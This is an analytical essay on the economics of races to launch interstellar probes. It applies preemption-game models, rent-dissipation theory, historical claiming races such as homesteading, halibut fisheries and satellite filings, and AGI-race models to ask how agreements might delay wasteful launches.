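Most of the launch races described so far have involved identical rivals who could see each other's progress and launches. Real rivals would probably differ in skill and resources and try to hide a good deal from each other. A gap in skill or resources tends to delay the first launch. Secrecy can delay it too, but the delay doesn't always save anything.

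### When one side improves more slowly

In the race where the first to launch gets 75% of the stars, suppose the weaker side's probes improve half as fast as the stronger side's. The stronger side's probes still have quality 1 − e^(−t/20), while the weaker side's have quality 1 − e^(−t/40). Each side would rather lead than follow once its own probes reach 33% quality. The stronger side reaches that level after 8 years, but it can wait because its rival would still rather follow. The weaker side reaches it after about 16 years, so the stronger side launches just before then, with probes of 56% quality.

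The weaker side still gets 0.25, as in an equal race, but the stronger side gets 0.42, so competition no longer equalizes the rents. The stronger side keeps the entire gain from the later launch, and the share of the total value lost falls from 50% to about 33%.

In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg (2015) studies two unequal firms more generally. The firms compete to go first only when both would rather lead than follow, so the competition can't start until the weaker firm wants to lead. In *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, Weeds (2000) likewise expects the more efficient of two firms to lead and earn more.

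The table shows the same calculation for larger gaps and larger first-mover shares. Each cell gives the date of the first launch and the share of the total value lost.

| Weaker side's rate of improvement | Leader gets 75% | Leader gets 90% | Leader gets 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8 years, 50% | 2.4 years, 80% | 0.2 years, 98% |
| Half as fast | 16 years, 33% | 4.7 years, 71% | 0.4 years, 97% |
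| A quarter as fast | 32 years, 15% | 9.4 years, 56% | 0.8 years, 95% |
| A tenth as fast | 81 years, 1% | 24 years, 28% | 2 years, 89% |

When the leader gets 75%, a tenfold gap practically ends the race. The race also ends if the weaker side's probes can never become good enough to make leading worthwhile. For example, if their quality never rose above 30%, the stronger side could wait as long to launch as it would with no rival.

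When the leader gets 99% of the stars, even a tenfold advantage hardly helps the stronger side. The weaker side can expect only 1% if it follows, so it would gamble on almost any probe that might work, and the stronger side has to launch before it does. How much the weaker side expects from second place can therefore matter more than how far behind it is. If the stronger side seemed likely to shut its rival out of space altogether, the rival would have a strong reason to gamble.

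A head start helps less than a faster rate of improvement. If both sides improve equally fast but one began a year earlier, that side can wait a year longer, which raises quality at launch from 33% to 37%.

To collect its rent, the stronger side must know roughly when the weaker side would launch. If it launches at 12 years to be safe, it gets 0.34 instead of 0.42. If it waits too long, the weaker side launches first and the stronger side gets 0.25.

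### Doubts about whether a rival can go first

In an equal race, a side that is beaten at the preemption date does no worse than if it had launched first, so it risks very little by waiting slightly longer, and it gains if the rival turns out to be unable to launch. Hendricks added uncertainty about the rival's ability to go first to the technology adoption game. Each firm might be an imitator, which can copy a new machine once the other firm has it but cannot adopt one first, and only the firm itself knows whether it is an imitator.

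A capable firm then has a reason to act like an imitator for a while. In equilibrium, capable firms wait for some time after the preemption date, then adopt at random dates no later than the leader's preferred date.

How long they hold off depends on how quickly the payoffs rise. Suppose that, from the preemption date on, the leader's payoff rises steadily at rate a and the follower's at rate b, and let p be the chance that the rival is an imitator. Capable firms hold off for a fraction

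p^((a − b)/a)

of the time between the preemption date and the leader's preferred date. If the follower's payoff rises 90% as fast as the leader's, a doubt of just 1% makes them wait for 63% of that time. If the follower's payoff doesn't rise at all, the same doubt makes them wait for only 1% of it.

The probe race resembles the less hopeful case, because the follower gets 0.25 no matter when the leader launches. If we apply Hendricks's equations to the equal race for 75% of the stars, a 10% chance that the rival could never go first delays the earliest launch from 8 years to 10, and a 50% chance delays it to 22. Small doubts about a rival can keep firms from racing early, but they would probably delay probe launches only a little.

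### Hidden progress

Secrecy has a stronger effect when rivals cannot see how good each other's work is. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, modelled two firms that improve an invention in secret until one of them patents it. Improvements arrive at random times and vary in size. Each firm knows how quickly improvements tend to arrive for its rival, but it observes only that the rival hasn't patented yet.

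Each firm patents once its invention is good enough, and that threshold falls over time. At first, the rival has probably made little progress, so a firm can wait until its invention is more valuable. Later, the rival may be just one improvement away from patenting, so a firm will patent a less valuable invention.

To illustrate their formulas with invented numbers, suppose each side makes one improvement a year on average, with exponentially distributed sizes. The interest rate is 5%, research costs nothing to continue, and the loser gets nothing. At the start, each side would wait for an invention worth about 20 average improvements before patenting, roughly the same as if it had no rival. If neither side ever patented, that threshold would eventually fall to about one average improvement.

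If both sides could see each other's progress, each would know when the other was close to patenting. Fear of being beaten would drive their decisions almost immediately, and they would stop by the time their combined work was worth about two average improvements. Hopenhayn and Squintani proved, under fairly mild conditions, that the race lasts longer on average when progress is secret. Competing firms still stop too early compared with a team that pools its information and shares the proceeds, at least when each firm's payoff depends only on its own invention.

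If this carries over to probes, leaks or spying on a rival's laboratory could bring launches forward. Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that easier industrial espionage may be one of several reasons American firms have taken out patents faster since the mid-1980s.

They also found that giving the winner more of the invention's value can make both firms wait longer, because it raises the value of both further improvements and patenting now. This happens when continuing the research costs a lot compared with turning the invention into a product. In a probe race, a more valuable prize might lead to better probes if most of the cost lay in research rather than the launch.

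A rival may also keep its existence secret, as can happen when scientists race to publish. In *Potential competition in preemption games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2012) found in a similar model that the pressure to move rises at some times and falls at others, so a long silence from possible rivals would be hard to interpret.

But openness can also slow a race. The stronger side in the unequal example can safely wait 16 years only if it knows that its rival is slow. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) argues similarly that, in a race between countries to build AGI, reliable monitoring would let the leader take its time while its rival was far behind. Near the end, though, a lagging country that saw it was about to lose might deploy an unsafe system in a last attempt to win. Openness therefore seems most useful when the gap is large and the race is far from over.

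### Hidden launches and targets

Hiding a launch differs from hiding progress because a rival that doesn't know the other side has already launched will keep preparing to launch first.

Suppose two equal rivals compete for a 75% share, with the first to launch also arriving first, but nobody can see a launch until long afterwards. If both planned to go on the same date, each would gain by going a day earlier, so neither can have a predictable date. They have to randomize. In equilibrium, neither launches before the usual preemption date of 8 years. The chance that a side has launched by the time its probes reach quality q is then

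1.5 − 0.5/q.

If launches are secret, the chance that a given side has launched is zero when probes reach 33% quality, one half at 50% and certain by 100%. The first launch typically comes at about 11 years, compared with 8 in an open race, but each side still gets 0.25 on average, and the rivals still lose half the total value. The leader sends better probes than it would in an open race, while the follower sends worse ones because it doesn't know that it could now wait.

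A launch would be difficult to hide today, because accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99% of light speed takes at least as much energy as the whole world uses in about eight hours. A civilization using a billionth of the Sun's output would consume that much in under two seconds, so a single launch might go unnoticed among its other activities. A launch of billions of probes would be easier to spot.

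Keeping targets secret could help the weaker side more than the stronger one. Below the speed ceiling, the richer side is sure to win only if plans are open, and Sandberg notes that secrecy and unpredictable choices would change the contest. Suppose there are 100 equally good stars, and the richer side has 80 units of energy while the poorer side has 20. All the probes have the same mass, so the side that puts more energy into its probe for a star gets there first. If the richer side knows its rival's plans, it can put more energy than its rival into the probe for every star.

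Now suppose neither side knows the other's targets. If the richer side spends 0.8 units on each star, the poorer side can spend slightly more than that on each of 24 stars and win them all. The richer side can reduce its losses by spending a random amount on each star, anywhere from nothing to 1.6 units. The poorer side then wins an average of 12 or 13 stars with its 20 units, however it divides them, as long as it spends no more than 1.6 on any one star. Secrecy therefore gives about an eighth of the stars to a side that would otherwise get none.

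This works only while extra energy still makes probes faster. At the speed ceiling, the richer side could send probes as fast as its rival's to all 100 stars. Hiding its targets would then gain the poorer side little unless it also hid an earlier launch.

A secret claim could matter more if probes can travel only short distances. Suppose the weaker side quietly settles one nearby star while its rival takes the others at a similar distance. If both sides' probes are equally fast and both build new ones equally quickly, the weaker side will be first to many of the stars beyond its own. It could end up with a whole region of the galaxy if it can hold its first star. This advantage mostly disappears if probes can fly directly from home to distant stars, because the stronger side's probes would already be on their way while the weaker side was still building a launcher at its first star.

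### When the prize is uncertain

A launcher may not know what the stars are worth, or how much of their value its probes would realize. By waiting, it can learn more and avoid a bad decision. Economists compare this to holding an option to buy a share, which lets its owner wait to see how the price moves. Investing early gives up the option, so a firm with no rivals should wait until it expects to do noticeably better than break even.

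Weeds studied what a rival does to this option. In her model, two firms decide when to start research on the same patent, whose value rises and falls at random. Starting costs K. From then on, the firm has a constant chance h of success per year, and the first to succeed takes everything. A firm with no rival should start when the patent's value reaches

K × (r + h − μ)/h × β/(β − 1),

where r is the interest rate and μ is the patent's expected growth rate. The first two factors give the break-even value. The last is the markup for giving up the option to wait, with

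β = 1/2 − μ/σ² + √((1/2 − μ/σ²)² + 2r/σ²),

where σ measures how much the value fluctuates. More fluctuation means a smaller β and a larger markup.

With an interest rate of 5%, no expected growth, 20% volatility and h = 0.2, a lone firm waits until the patent is worth 86% more than the break-even value. If it faces an identical rival, one of the two firms starts when the patent is only about 5% above break-even, so rivalry removes almost all of the value of waiting.

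But Weeds also found conditions in which two rivals wait longer than a lone firm would. When one firm starts research, its rival has a reason to start sooner, which sets off a patent race. Both firms can foresee this, so they may wait until the prize is large enough for them to start together. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until somebody sprints. She calculates that this delay is more likely when the prize's value fluctuates a lot, success takes a long time and interest rates are high.

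The pack of runners seems a better comparison for starting a crash programme to build probes than for launching them, because a rival can still overtake a programme that starts first. A launch at the speed ceiling may decide the winner at once, which is like a very high chance of success in Weeds's model. She found that in that case one firm starts as soon as it can break even, without allowing for the value of waiting.

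Uncertainty also means bad news could start a race. Steg describes firms that are waiting for profits to rise further when a fall brings back the advantage of going first. This cannot happen in the older models without uncertainty, where conditions only improve. By analogy, two launchers might be waiting for better probes until a setback made second place look much worse, and then both would hurry to launch.

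### A disaster that would ruin both sides

Tan's *The Suicide Region*, an earlier draft of the paper on shared catastrophic risk, adds the danger of a global disaster to this kind of model. Two countries are racing to deploy AGI. The probability that it is safe is

π = 1 − e^(−λτ),

where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how quickly that research makes progress. The leader pays a cost I to deploy. If the system is safe, it is worth V, and the follower gets a fraction f of that. If the system is unsafe, both countries lose D.

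Leading becomes better than following when V exceeds

I/((1 − 2f)π).

D cancels out, as shared harm did in the launch example. However, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only when V exceeds

(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − f)π).

Suppose I is 1, D is 10, the system has a 50% chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. The countries will race to deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, even though deploying is worthwhile only above 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the suicide region. If the disaster is ten times worse, the range becomes 2 to 102. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of prizes for which the countries deploy at an expected loss.

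The danger can even speed up the race if each country thinks its own system is safer. With D at 20, a country that puts its own chance of being safe at 50% and its rival's at 45% would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, just to stop the rival. For the same reason, Tan expects a smaller disaster to do little to calm the race unless governments respond by changing who pays or who gets the prize.

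Tan revised one proposed remedy between drafts, a payment the leader would make after a disaster. The December 2025 draft gives a formula for the payment needed to close the suicide region, but that payment falls to zero when the follower gets nothing, which is when the pressure to race is greatest. The May 2026 revision sets the payment at 2D, which makes more sense because the two countries together lose 2D in a disaster. In the example, the leader would then wait until the prize was worth 22.

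How far this applies to probes depends on whom a bad one would harm. A self-replicating machine that ran out of control in the solar system might harm everyone, as in Tan's model, but a probe that broke down 1,000 light years away would mainly harm its owner. Suppose a probe fails with probability 1 − q, and its launcher alone then loses as much as all the stars are worth. In the equal race for a 75% share, the first launch would come at 25 years with 71% quality, instead of at 8 years with 33%.

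Mistaken confidence would have the opposite effect. Suppose a failure would do that much harm to both sides, and each thinks its rival's probes are ten percentage points more likely to fail than its own. Each would want to launch first after only four and a half years, with probes it considers 20% finished. Rivals who distrusted each other's values could easily judge each other's settlements this way.

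### Whether the race has already begun

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organization RAND, sets out the more hopeful model that Tan contrasts with a race already under way. Two identical countries each choose a normal or an accelerated programme without seeing the other's choice. The first to build AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c because of the extra danger.

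A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 1 − x. This is worth more than the danger it creates when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Both countries then accelerate, although both would do better if neither did. If c is larger than the left side, neither gains by being the first to accelerate, so mutual restraint can last. Mutual acceleration can also last, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate will bear c whatever it does, so the danger doesn't affect its decision, as in Tan's model.

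Suppose the leader in a probe race gets 75% of the stars and the follower 25%, and accelerating alone raises a side's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. That side then gains an average of 15% of the stars by accelerating alone. Rivals could both hold back if each thought the danger of rushing outweighed that gain. If the leader got 99% of the stars, the danger would have to outweigh a gain of about 29%.

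In another version, Abraham and colleagues let the countries invest over repeated rounds, and in each round there is a probability p that AGI does not arrive. Restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is probably far off and normal development brings good returns in the meantime. It can last if p is high enough, both countries earn more from normal development than they would if both accelerated, and each plans to accelerate permanently once its rival does. This threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing.

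That argument is weaker for probes. The returns from a few more years of normal industry in the solar system are tiny compared with billions of galaxies, so they would restrain only players who cared much more about the near future. The model also assumes that the countries are identical and agree on the size of the danger. Rivals who disagreed might each think they were playing a different game.

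### What would reveal the kind of race

Tests of the rivals' replicators and engines would show the gap between the two sides better than counts of their rockets. It would be especially useful to know whether the weaker side's probes were getting close to the quality at which it would rather launch first than follow.

Behaviour inside the solar system might show what second place would be worth. If the first country or company to mine asteroids left room for others, its rivals could reasonably expect some of the stars as well, but they would have good reason to gamble if it used its lead to keep them out. Test flights could show whether telescopes can detect a small probe as it leaves and work out where it is going. Trials of replicators on remote asteroids would give some idea of whether a failure would stay local or threaten everyone.

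Rivals could tell from each other's spending and safety testing whether the race had already begun. If one side had begun skipping tests it used to run, the other could no longer count on mutual restraint. A quiet programme would be harder to interpret, because a capable side may gain by looking like an imitator, in which case its rival might not learn the truth until the launch.

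## How much of a prize races use up: theory and record

In the simplest launch race, two equal rivals waste a fraction 2s − 1 of the stars' value, where s is the leader's share. They waste all of it only if the follower gets nothing, which is the case economists studied first. In 1968, Yoram Barzel asked when inventors would introduce an innovation if the first to do so owned it permanently. He found that they would introduce it too early, when the later profits only just made up for the early losses.

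### Ten years too soon

Haddock's *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* (1986) retells Barzel's model as a story about farmland. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an empty plot in the West, they would earn an amount that rises by 10 every year, reaching 200 in a certain year and continuing to rise after that. The best plan is to leave the plot empty until that year and then move. At an interest rate of 10%, the extra income from moving is worth 1,100 at the time of the move.

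If the plot belongs to whoever occupies it first, anyone who waits that long will lose it to someone who moves earlier. Moving a year early means giving up only 10, which is little compared with the value of the land. Someone else would then give up 30 to move two years early, and so on. The winner moves ten years early, when the land yields half of what the same effort earns in the East. The losses over those ten years cancel the entire gain.

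The rush is worse when the racers are more patient. With these figures, the farmer arrives too early by a number of years equal to one divided by the interest rate. At 5% that is 20 years, and at first the land yields nothing. A launcher who cared about the next billion years would have an interest rate close to zero, and might accept a very long period of losses to secure a claim.

Once the right year to start farming has passed, land settled too early produces as much as it would have if nobody had hurried. That might not be true of a star settled by a bad probe.

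*The Race for Property Rights* (Anderson and Hill 1990) applies this kind of reasoning to the American frontier, where free land gave settlers a reason to claim plots before they were worth farming.

### What cost differences save

Barzel's farmers lose everything because they are identical. Lueck and Miceli (2004), in *Property Law*, set out a more general model in which claimants can differ. Claiming an asset costs C, and its yearly income starts at R and grows at a rate g, which is below the interest rate r. A lone claimant waits until a year's income covers the interest on the cost of claiming:

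Re^(gt) = rC.

Identical rivals claim the asset as soon as all its future income is worth the cost:

Re^(gt)/(r − g) = C.

With an interest rate of 5% and growth of 2%, the race brings the claim forward by about 25 years and leaves no surplus.

If one claimant can do the job more cheaply, it only has to move just before its closest rival would break even, so it keeps the difference between their costs. The table compares that gain with what the cheaper claimant would have earned with no rival, using the same interest and growth rates.

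| Cost advantage | Share of the surplus kept |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| 5% | 25% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 20% | 77% |
| 40% | 100% |

A modest advantage therefore saves most of the surplus. But in the unequal launch race, even a side whose probes improved ten times as fast kept very little when the leader got 99% of the stars. The difference is that launching a bad probe cost nothing in that example. If launches were expensive, a weaker side would have to wait until it had a reasonable chance of recovering its costs.

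Lueck and Miceli add that rivals may spend money copying the methods of the claimant with lower costs. If they copy them completely, all claimants are identical again and the surplus disappears. This seems an extreme case, since some advantages come from talent or luck. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, an essay from the Iowa Law Review, likewise notes that early models predicted a total loss, but later theory and observation showed that some claimants kept making money.

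### Other routes to a total loss

Aidt and Hillman mention two kinds of contest that use up the whole prize. In one, anyone can enter and contestants are indifferent to risk, so new ones keep entering until the average contestant makes no profit. Competition also leaves Hanson's frontier settlers with no surplus.

The other is an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder gets the prize but everyone pays their bid. If two people bid for $100, each does best to bid a random amount between zero and $100. They pay $50 each on average, so together they pay as much as the prize is worth.

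Chance makes such contests less wasteful. If each contestant's probability of winning is proportional to what it spends, two equal contestants together spend half the prize's value, though ten would spend 90% of it. Sending many fragile probes and hoping one gets through resembles this contest. A race at the speed ceiling is closer to the all-pay auction, because even a slight lead guarantees a win.

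One contestant can also win every race and gain nothing overall. Riordan and Salant (1994), in *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology*, modelled two firms that repeatedly buy newer versions of a technology. If the firms compete on price, the same firm buys every new version, each time early enough to keep its rival out, and the discounted value of its profits is zero. This need not happen if they compete on quantity, where a firm with older technology can still make money. So if one side took all the stars, that would not show that the race had used up little of their value.

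In *Understanding Rent Dissipation* (1987), Fudenberg and Tirole used rent dissipation to illustrate the value of game theory in studying industries. In their 1985 model of a technology race, competition uses up only part of the prize, since both firms still make a profit.

### Losses and transfers

If two sides would use a galaxy equally well, the total value is the same whichever of them gets it. Racing for it still wastes the energy that one side burns to get there first, and any value that its hurried probe fails to realize. If each side thinks the other would use the galaxy badly, though, both will regard losing it as a waste.

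Haddock illustrates the distinction with a firm that enters a monopolist's market. The monopolist loses money, but lower prices benefit customers by more than the monopolist loses. When another farmer joins a race for empty land, nobody gains in this way, because the extra effort only changes who gets the land or makes someone occupy it sooner.

An auction turns much of what a race would waste into a payment to the government. Bidders for the Western plot would offer up to 1,100 for the right to use it from the best date, and the government could spend the money on something else. But Haddock notes that if governments can enrich themselves by taking ownership of plots and selling them, they will compete to do so. With no authority above the launchers, a contest for stars would start with this competition for ownership.

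Haddock does see some merit in rewarding whoever comes first when nobody yet knows what there is to claim. If explorers had no hope of keeping what they found, few would look. This defence is weak for galaxies, which astronomers can already see, but somewhat stronger for the probes, which somebody still has to invent.

### Homesteading

The American Homestead Act of 1862 gave settlers land if they lived on it for five years, built a house and improved the property. *Late Homesteading* (Allen and Leonard 2024) reports that 270 million acres had passed into private ownership this way by 1934, when homesteading had largely ended. People could also buy much of the same land for $1.25 an acre, or $200 for a standard plot of 160 acres. The government received the buyer's $200, while a homesteader who came too early worked for years on land that didn't yet yield enough to justify the effort.

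In Oklahoma, thousands of people raced to claim plots in five land rushes, while a lottery decided who got the land in another opening. In *Rationing by racing and the Oklahoma land rushes*, Allen and Leonard (2020) assembled records of more than 73,000 claims from these events. Bohanon and Coelho (1998) compared the rushes with the lottery and concluded that participants had lost some, and possibly all, of the benefit of the free land.

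*How many rushed during the Oklahoma land openings*, a 2020 study based on land grants and census records, found that historical accounts greatly overstate the size of the crowds. Smaller crowds would mean a smaller loss, because every person who raced and got nothing added to the loss without adding any farmland.

The economist Douglas Allen (1991), in *Homesteading and Property Rights*, offers a different explanation of why the government gave the land away. He argued that hurried settlement helped the United States secure territory that others also claimed, because a large number of settlers made the government's claim much harder to challenge. Bidders at an auction would have offered little for land the government couldn't protect.

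In *Establishing Economic Property Rights by Giving Away an Empire*, Allen (2019) extended the argument to railroads, which got their first transcontinental land grant in the same year as the Homestead Act. He accepted that giving land away used up at least part of its value, but thought it was rational because it established ownership and made later sales possible.

However, most homesteading came after the Confederacy and the foreign threats had gone. Of the 1.27 million homesteads that Allen and Leonard counted in 16 western states, 63% dated from after 1895. They argue that the government was by then worried that judges might order it to return the large areas of land it had taken from Native tribes by breaking or rewriting treaties. Once settlers had filled the land, the dispossession was permanent even where the government later lost in court. *Why the Rush?* (Allen and Leonard, 2026)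 argues that homesteading secured the frontier without military force.

By Allen's argument, a rush can make sense for a government even if it wastes much of the land's value. A state that feared losing a whole region of space might knowingly send poor probes just to occupy it. But Native tribes and other claimants lost the territory that the United States gained, so the gain doesn't offset the waste if we count everyone.

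Homesteaders, like probe launchers, could see the prize in advance and expected to keep whatever they reached first. But land offices and courts protected their claims, so a family could hold 160 acres without an army, while settlers at a distant star would have to defend their claim themselves. A homesteader found out within a few harvests whether a farm worked, and if it failed, someone else could try. A family that needed an income also lost by waiting, whereas a lone launcher could wait for decades and lose almost nothing. A race between launchers would therefore give up more of the benefit of waiting than a race between homesteaders did.

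### The halibut derbies

Fishing boats race for a catch that renews itself, and they can repeat the mistake every year. In the Pacific halibut fishery, regulators limited the total catch and closed the season once boats reached the limit. Each crew wanted to catch as much as possible before then, so crews fished faster and regulators kept shortening the season. Off Washington, Oregon and California, the season shrank from 49 days in 1982 to 10 hours in 1993. In the central Gulf of Alaska, it shrank from 11 days to two.

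The Environmental Defense Fund reports in *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program* that in the last years of the old system, the Alaskan fleet landed its whole limit of about 43 million pounds within a few days. Arne Fuglvog, a fisherman from Petersburg, Alaska, told PBS in *Management, Overfishing, & Alaskan Halibut* that crews set as much gear as they could in 24 or 48 hours. In bad weather they didn't always get it back, and the abandoned gear kept killing fish.

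The rush also reduced the value of the landed fish, much as racing lowered the quality of the protein structures in Hill and Stein's study. People can eat only a limited amount of fresh halibut in a week, so when a catch arrives all at once, much of it has to be processed. *Market Rent Dissipation in Regulated Open Access Fisheries* (Homans and Wilen, 2000) modelled this effect and found that much of the gain from ending a fishing race comes from selling more fish fresh.

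In 1991, Canada gave each vessel its own share of the catch, and the season there grew to seven months. Alaska introduced individual quotas in 1995. A crew with a quota had no reason to race others to the fish, and Fuglvog said he could now choose which days to fish over an eight-month season and go out when prices were high.

The improvement came without a bigger catch. The International Pacific Halibut Commission's *1995 Annual Report* gives a coastwide catch of 43.8 million pounds, the lowest in 11 years, as the halibut population continued to decline. The waste under the old rules came from extra effort, lost gear and lower-quality fish.

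The halibut race is probably the clearest historical example of a race lowering the quality of a prize. A probe race would share its main cause, because a claimant would own only what it took before others did. But halibut crews met the same rivals every season, and everyone could see the damage within days. They also had a regulator that could change the rules, and Alaska could watch Canada try quotas first. Launchers might get only one attempt at a star, and they wouldn't see the results for years or even millions of years.

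Ending a race by handing out shares can reward the people who raced. Lueck and Miceli note that fisheries have based quotas on past catches, so boats that had caught more received larger quotas. Launchers who expected a similar settlement might hurry to build a record of claims before it came.

### Whales and satellites

The amount of waste depends partly on what a competitor must do to claim the prize. In nineteenth-century Atlantic whaling, a crew usually owned a whale only if its harpoon was fixed to the whale and the line still held. For sperm whales, which were more aggressive, the crew whose harpoon struck first kept its claim as long as it stayed in pursuit. Lueck and Miceli think the law tends to choose rules like these to avoid wasted effort. They find that for land and other lasting assets, the law often recognizes a claim early, before a wasteful race begins.

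Satellite operators can claim an orbit and radio frequencies on paper, through a government filing with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio. Later applicants generally have to avoid interfering with earlier ones. Lueck and Miceli note that first possessors have claimed positions in geosynchronous orbit, where satellites circle in step with the Earth's rotation.

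A filing costs far less than a satellite, so governments had reason to claim more than they needed. In the late 1980s Tonga, which had no satellites, filed for 16 orbital positions, though it later settled for far fewer. Such filings, which engineers call "paper satellites", waste little hardware but can keep others from using an orbit.

The ITU now gives an operator seven years from its filing to start using the frequencies. In 2019 it added milestones for large groups of satellites in lower orbits. An operator that files for 10,000 satellites must have 1,000 in orbit within nine years of filing, 5,000 within 12 and all of them within 14, or accept a smaller claim. These milestones discourage empty claims but bring back some pressure to launch early, since an operator may have to launch satellites before it has the customers or the best design for them.

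Like orbits, stars belong to no country, and a claim to one could be valuable long before anyone was ready to use it. A paper claim would remove the need to send a bad probe to hold a place. But satellite operators have a strong reason to respect each other's filings, because two satellites using the same frequency can ruin both signals. Launchers aiming at the same star might have no such reason. Deployment would also be harder to check, since proof of arrival at a star 1,000 light years away couldn't reach Earth until at least 2,000 years after launch.

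### Preemption in the laboratory

Historical races differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of having a rival. Anderson, Friedman and Oprea (2010) isolated it in *Preemption Games* with a computer game played for money. According to their 2008 working paper, 72 students at the University of California, Santa Cruz, watched the value of an investment move up or down by 3% five times a second, with a tendency to rise. Players could buy the investment at any time and earned its value minus a private cost between 50 and 80.

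The opportunity could also vanish at any moment, lasting on average about half a minute in one version and just over a minute in the other. Students played 10 rounds alone, then 25 rounds in randomly chosen groups of three, where only the first to buy earned anything, and finally 10 more rounds alone.

A player alone should wait until the value is 50% above their cost in the shorter version and 80% above it in the longer one. With two rivals, the player should buy by the time the value has risen a third of the way from their cost to 80, the highest possible cost. A player with a cost of 50 should therefore buy at 75 in the shorter version or 90 in the longer one when alone, but at no more than 60 with two rivals.

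The students behaved much as the theory predicted. Playing alone, they typically bought at about 80 in the shorter version and 87 in the longer one, somewhat sooner than was best for them. In groups, they bought at about 66 or 67 in both versions. The longer version made waiting more valuable, but only lone players waited longer in it.

The player with the lowest cost won about 80% of the time, and the one with the highest cost won less than 5%. Higher-cost players won mostly when the costs were close. As in Lueck and Miceli's model, differences in cost let the winner keep some profit.

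With practice, the students settled for smaller profits in order to go first. Initially they waited for a profit of seven or eight points, whatever their cost. Over the 25 rounds, the fitted trend in that profit fell to about four and a half points in the shorter version and under three in the longer one. In the centipede experiments, by contrast, players rarely stopped at the first opportunity. Both players in those games could gain if the game continued, but here a player who let someone else go first got nothing.

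Like the students' game, a probe race could have hidden costs, an irreversible choice and a large reward for going first. But the students had many attempts and saw everyone's results after each round. Governments launching probes for the first time might be more cautious than experienced players, or might misjudge their rivals badly.

The stars also wouldn't vanish after a minute, as the investment in the game could. If that investment could never disappear and players didn't mind waiting, a lone player would have no reason to buy while its value still tended to rise. But each of three rivals would still buy by the time the value had risen a third of the way from their own cost to 80.

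## Agreements that would remove the reason to race

Halibut crews stopped racing once quotas kept faster boats from catching more fish. Some writers on space settlement think a launch race would also result from bad rules, and that governments could fix those rules before anyone was ready to launch. The main proposals come from MacAskill and Moorhouse and from Forethought. None of them treats the launch as a timing game, but we can, using the invented numbers from the earlier examples.

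### Two ways to change the payoffs

In the basic race, the first launch comes when s·q = 1 − s. An agreement can delay it by bringing the first-mover share, s, closer to one half, even if the agreement might not hold. Suppose the leader would get 90% of the stars without an agreement, and there is an even chance that an agreement to split them equally will hold. The leader then expects 70%, so the first launch comes at 11 years instead of 2.4, and the share of the total value lost falls from 80% to 40%. The loss falls in proportion to the chance that the agreement holds.

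An agreement can also punish whoever launches early. With a penalty F, the first launch comes when

s·q − F = 1 − s.

If the leader gets 75% of the stars, rivals will wait for perfect probes only if the penalty for launching early is worth half of all the stars. If the leader gets 90%, the penalty has to be worth 80%. No ordinary sanction would matter that much to a player who mainly wants distant galaxies, but one might be enough to deter a government that cares more about its own safety and prosperity on Earth.

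### Dividing the stars while the winner is unknown

Two rivals who each have a fair chance of winning may both prefer a guaranteed share to racing. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have equal chances of gaining an unbeatable lead. The winner would end up with 10,000 units and the loser with 1. If each side values every tenfold increase equally, it would value this gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while an even split would give it 5,000.

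Since each side needs only 100 units to prefer a deal, 98% of the total is left to bargain over. If the United States had a 90% chance of winning, only 60% would be left, and at 99% only 9%. Both sides would accept an even split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. Forethought shows that the expected gains from a deal can only shrink with time. If the odds are even today and news will soon move them to 90–10 in favor of either side, waiting would shrink the gains by more than a third.

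MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly argue that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of all of it and a 20% chance of nothing. Both arguments assume that the rivals dislike risk. A player who valued the billionth galaxy as much as the first would hardly care whether it got half the galaxies or an even chance of all of them.

In a launch race, however, even that player would gain from a deal, because racing destroys value. When the leader gets 75%, equal rivals each get 0.25 by racing and 0.5 by waiting for mature probes and splitting the stars. If the weaker side's probes improve half as fast, the stronger side gets 0.42 by racing, so it still prefers an even split. If they improve a tenth as fast, the stronger side gets 0.74 by racing and would refuse one. But a race that unequal wastes only about 1% of the value, so an agreement would save little.

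The harder problem is making the winner keep its promise. *On owning galaxies* rejects the idea that people will be able to exchange today's AI shares for galaxies, and calls it a failure of imagination to expect property rights to survive superintelligence. A treaty on paper would be open to the same doubt. Forethought accepts that neither courts nor a damaged reputation would restrain a power that could take everything, and considers several other safeguards:

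- The two sides could grow in step and punish small breaches, as arms control treaties try to do with satellites and inspections.
- Each could hand some of its decisions to AI systems that would enforce the terms even against its own interests.
- They could jointly build an AI-controlled force strong enough to deter either of them.
- They could merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did, until each depended on the other.

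An agreement to grow in step works only if no single breach is decisive, but launching probes at the maximum possible speed might be decisive. Each side would therefore have to respond when the other prepares to launch, and those preparations could be hidden. Using AIs to enforce an agreement has a similar weakness, since one side may be unable to check what the other's AI would actually do. Forethought is unsure whether such a deal is possible but is "more hopeful than not".

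### What the Outer Space Treaty leaves open

Any division of the stars would also have to fit existing law. Article II of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from acquiring any part of outer space "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". Reaching a star first would therefore give a country no legal title to it. An agreement that split the galaxies into national territories would probably break the same article, so the parties would have to amend the treaty or share something other than sovereignty.

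The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid sending a probe to another star. Article I leaves all states free to explore and use space, and under Article VIII owners keep what they launch, including objects "landed or constructed on a celestial body". If that rule covers everything a self-replicating probe builds, a launcher could own all the machinery around a star without claiming the star itself.

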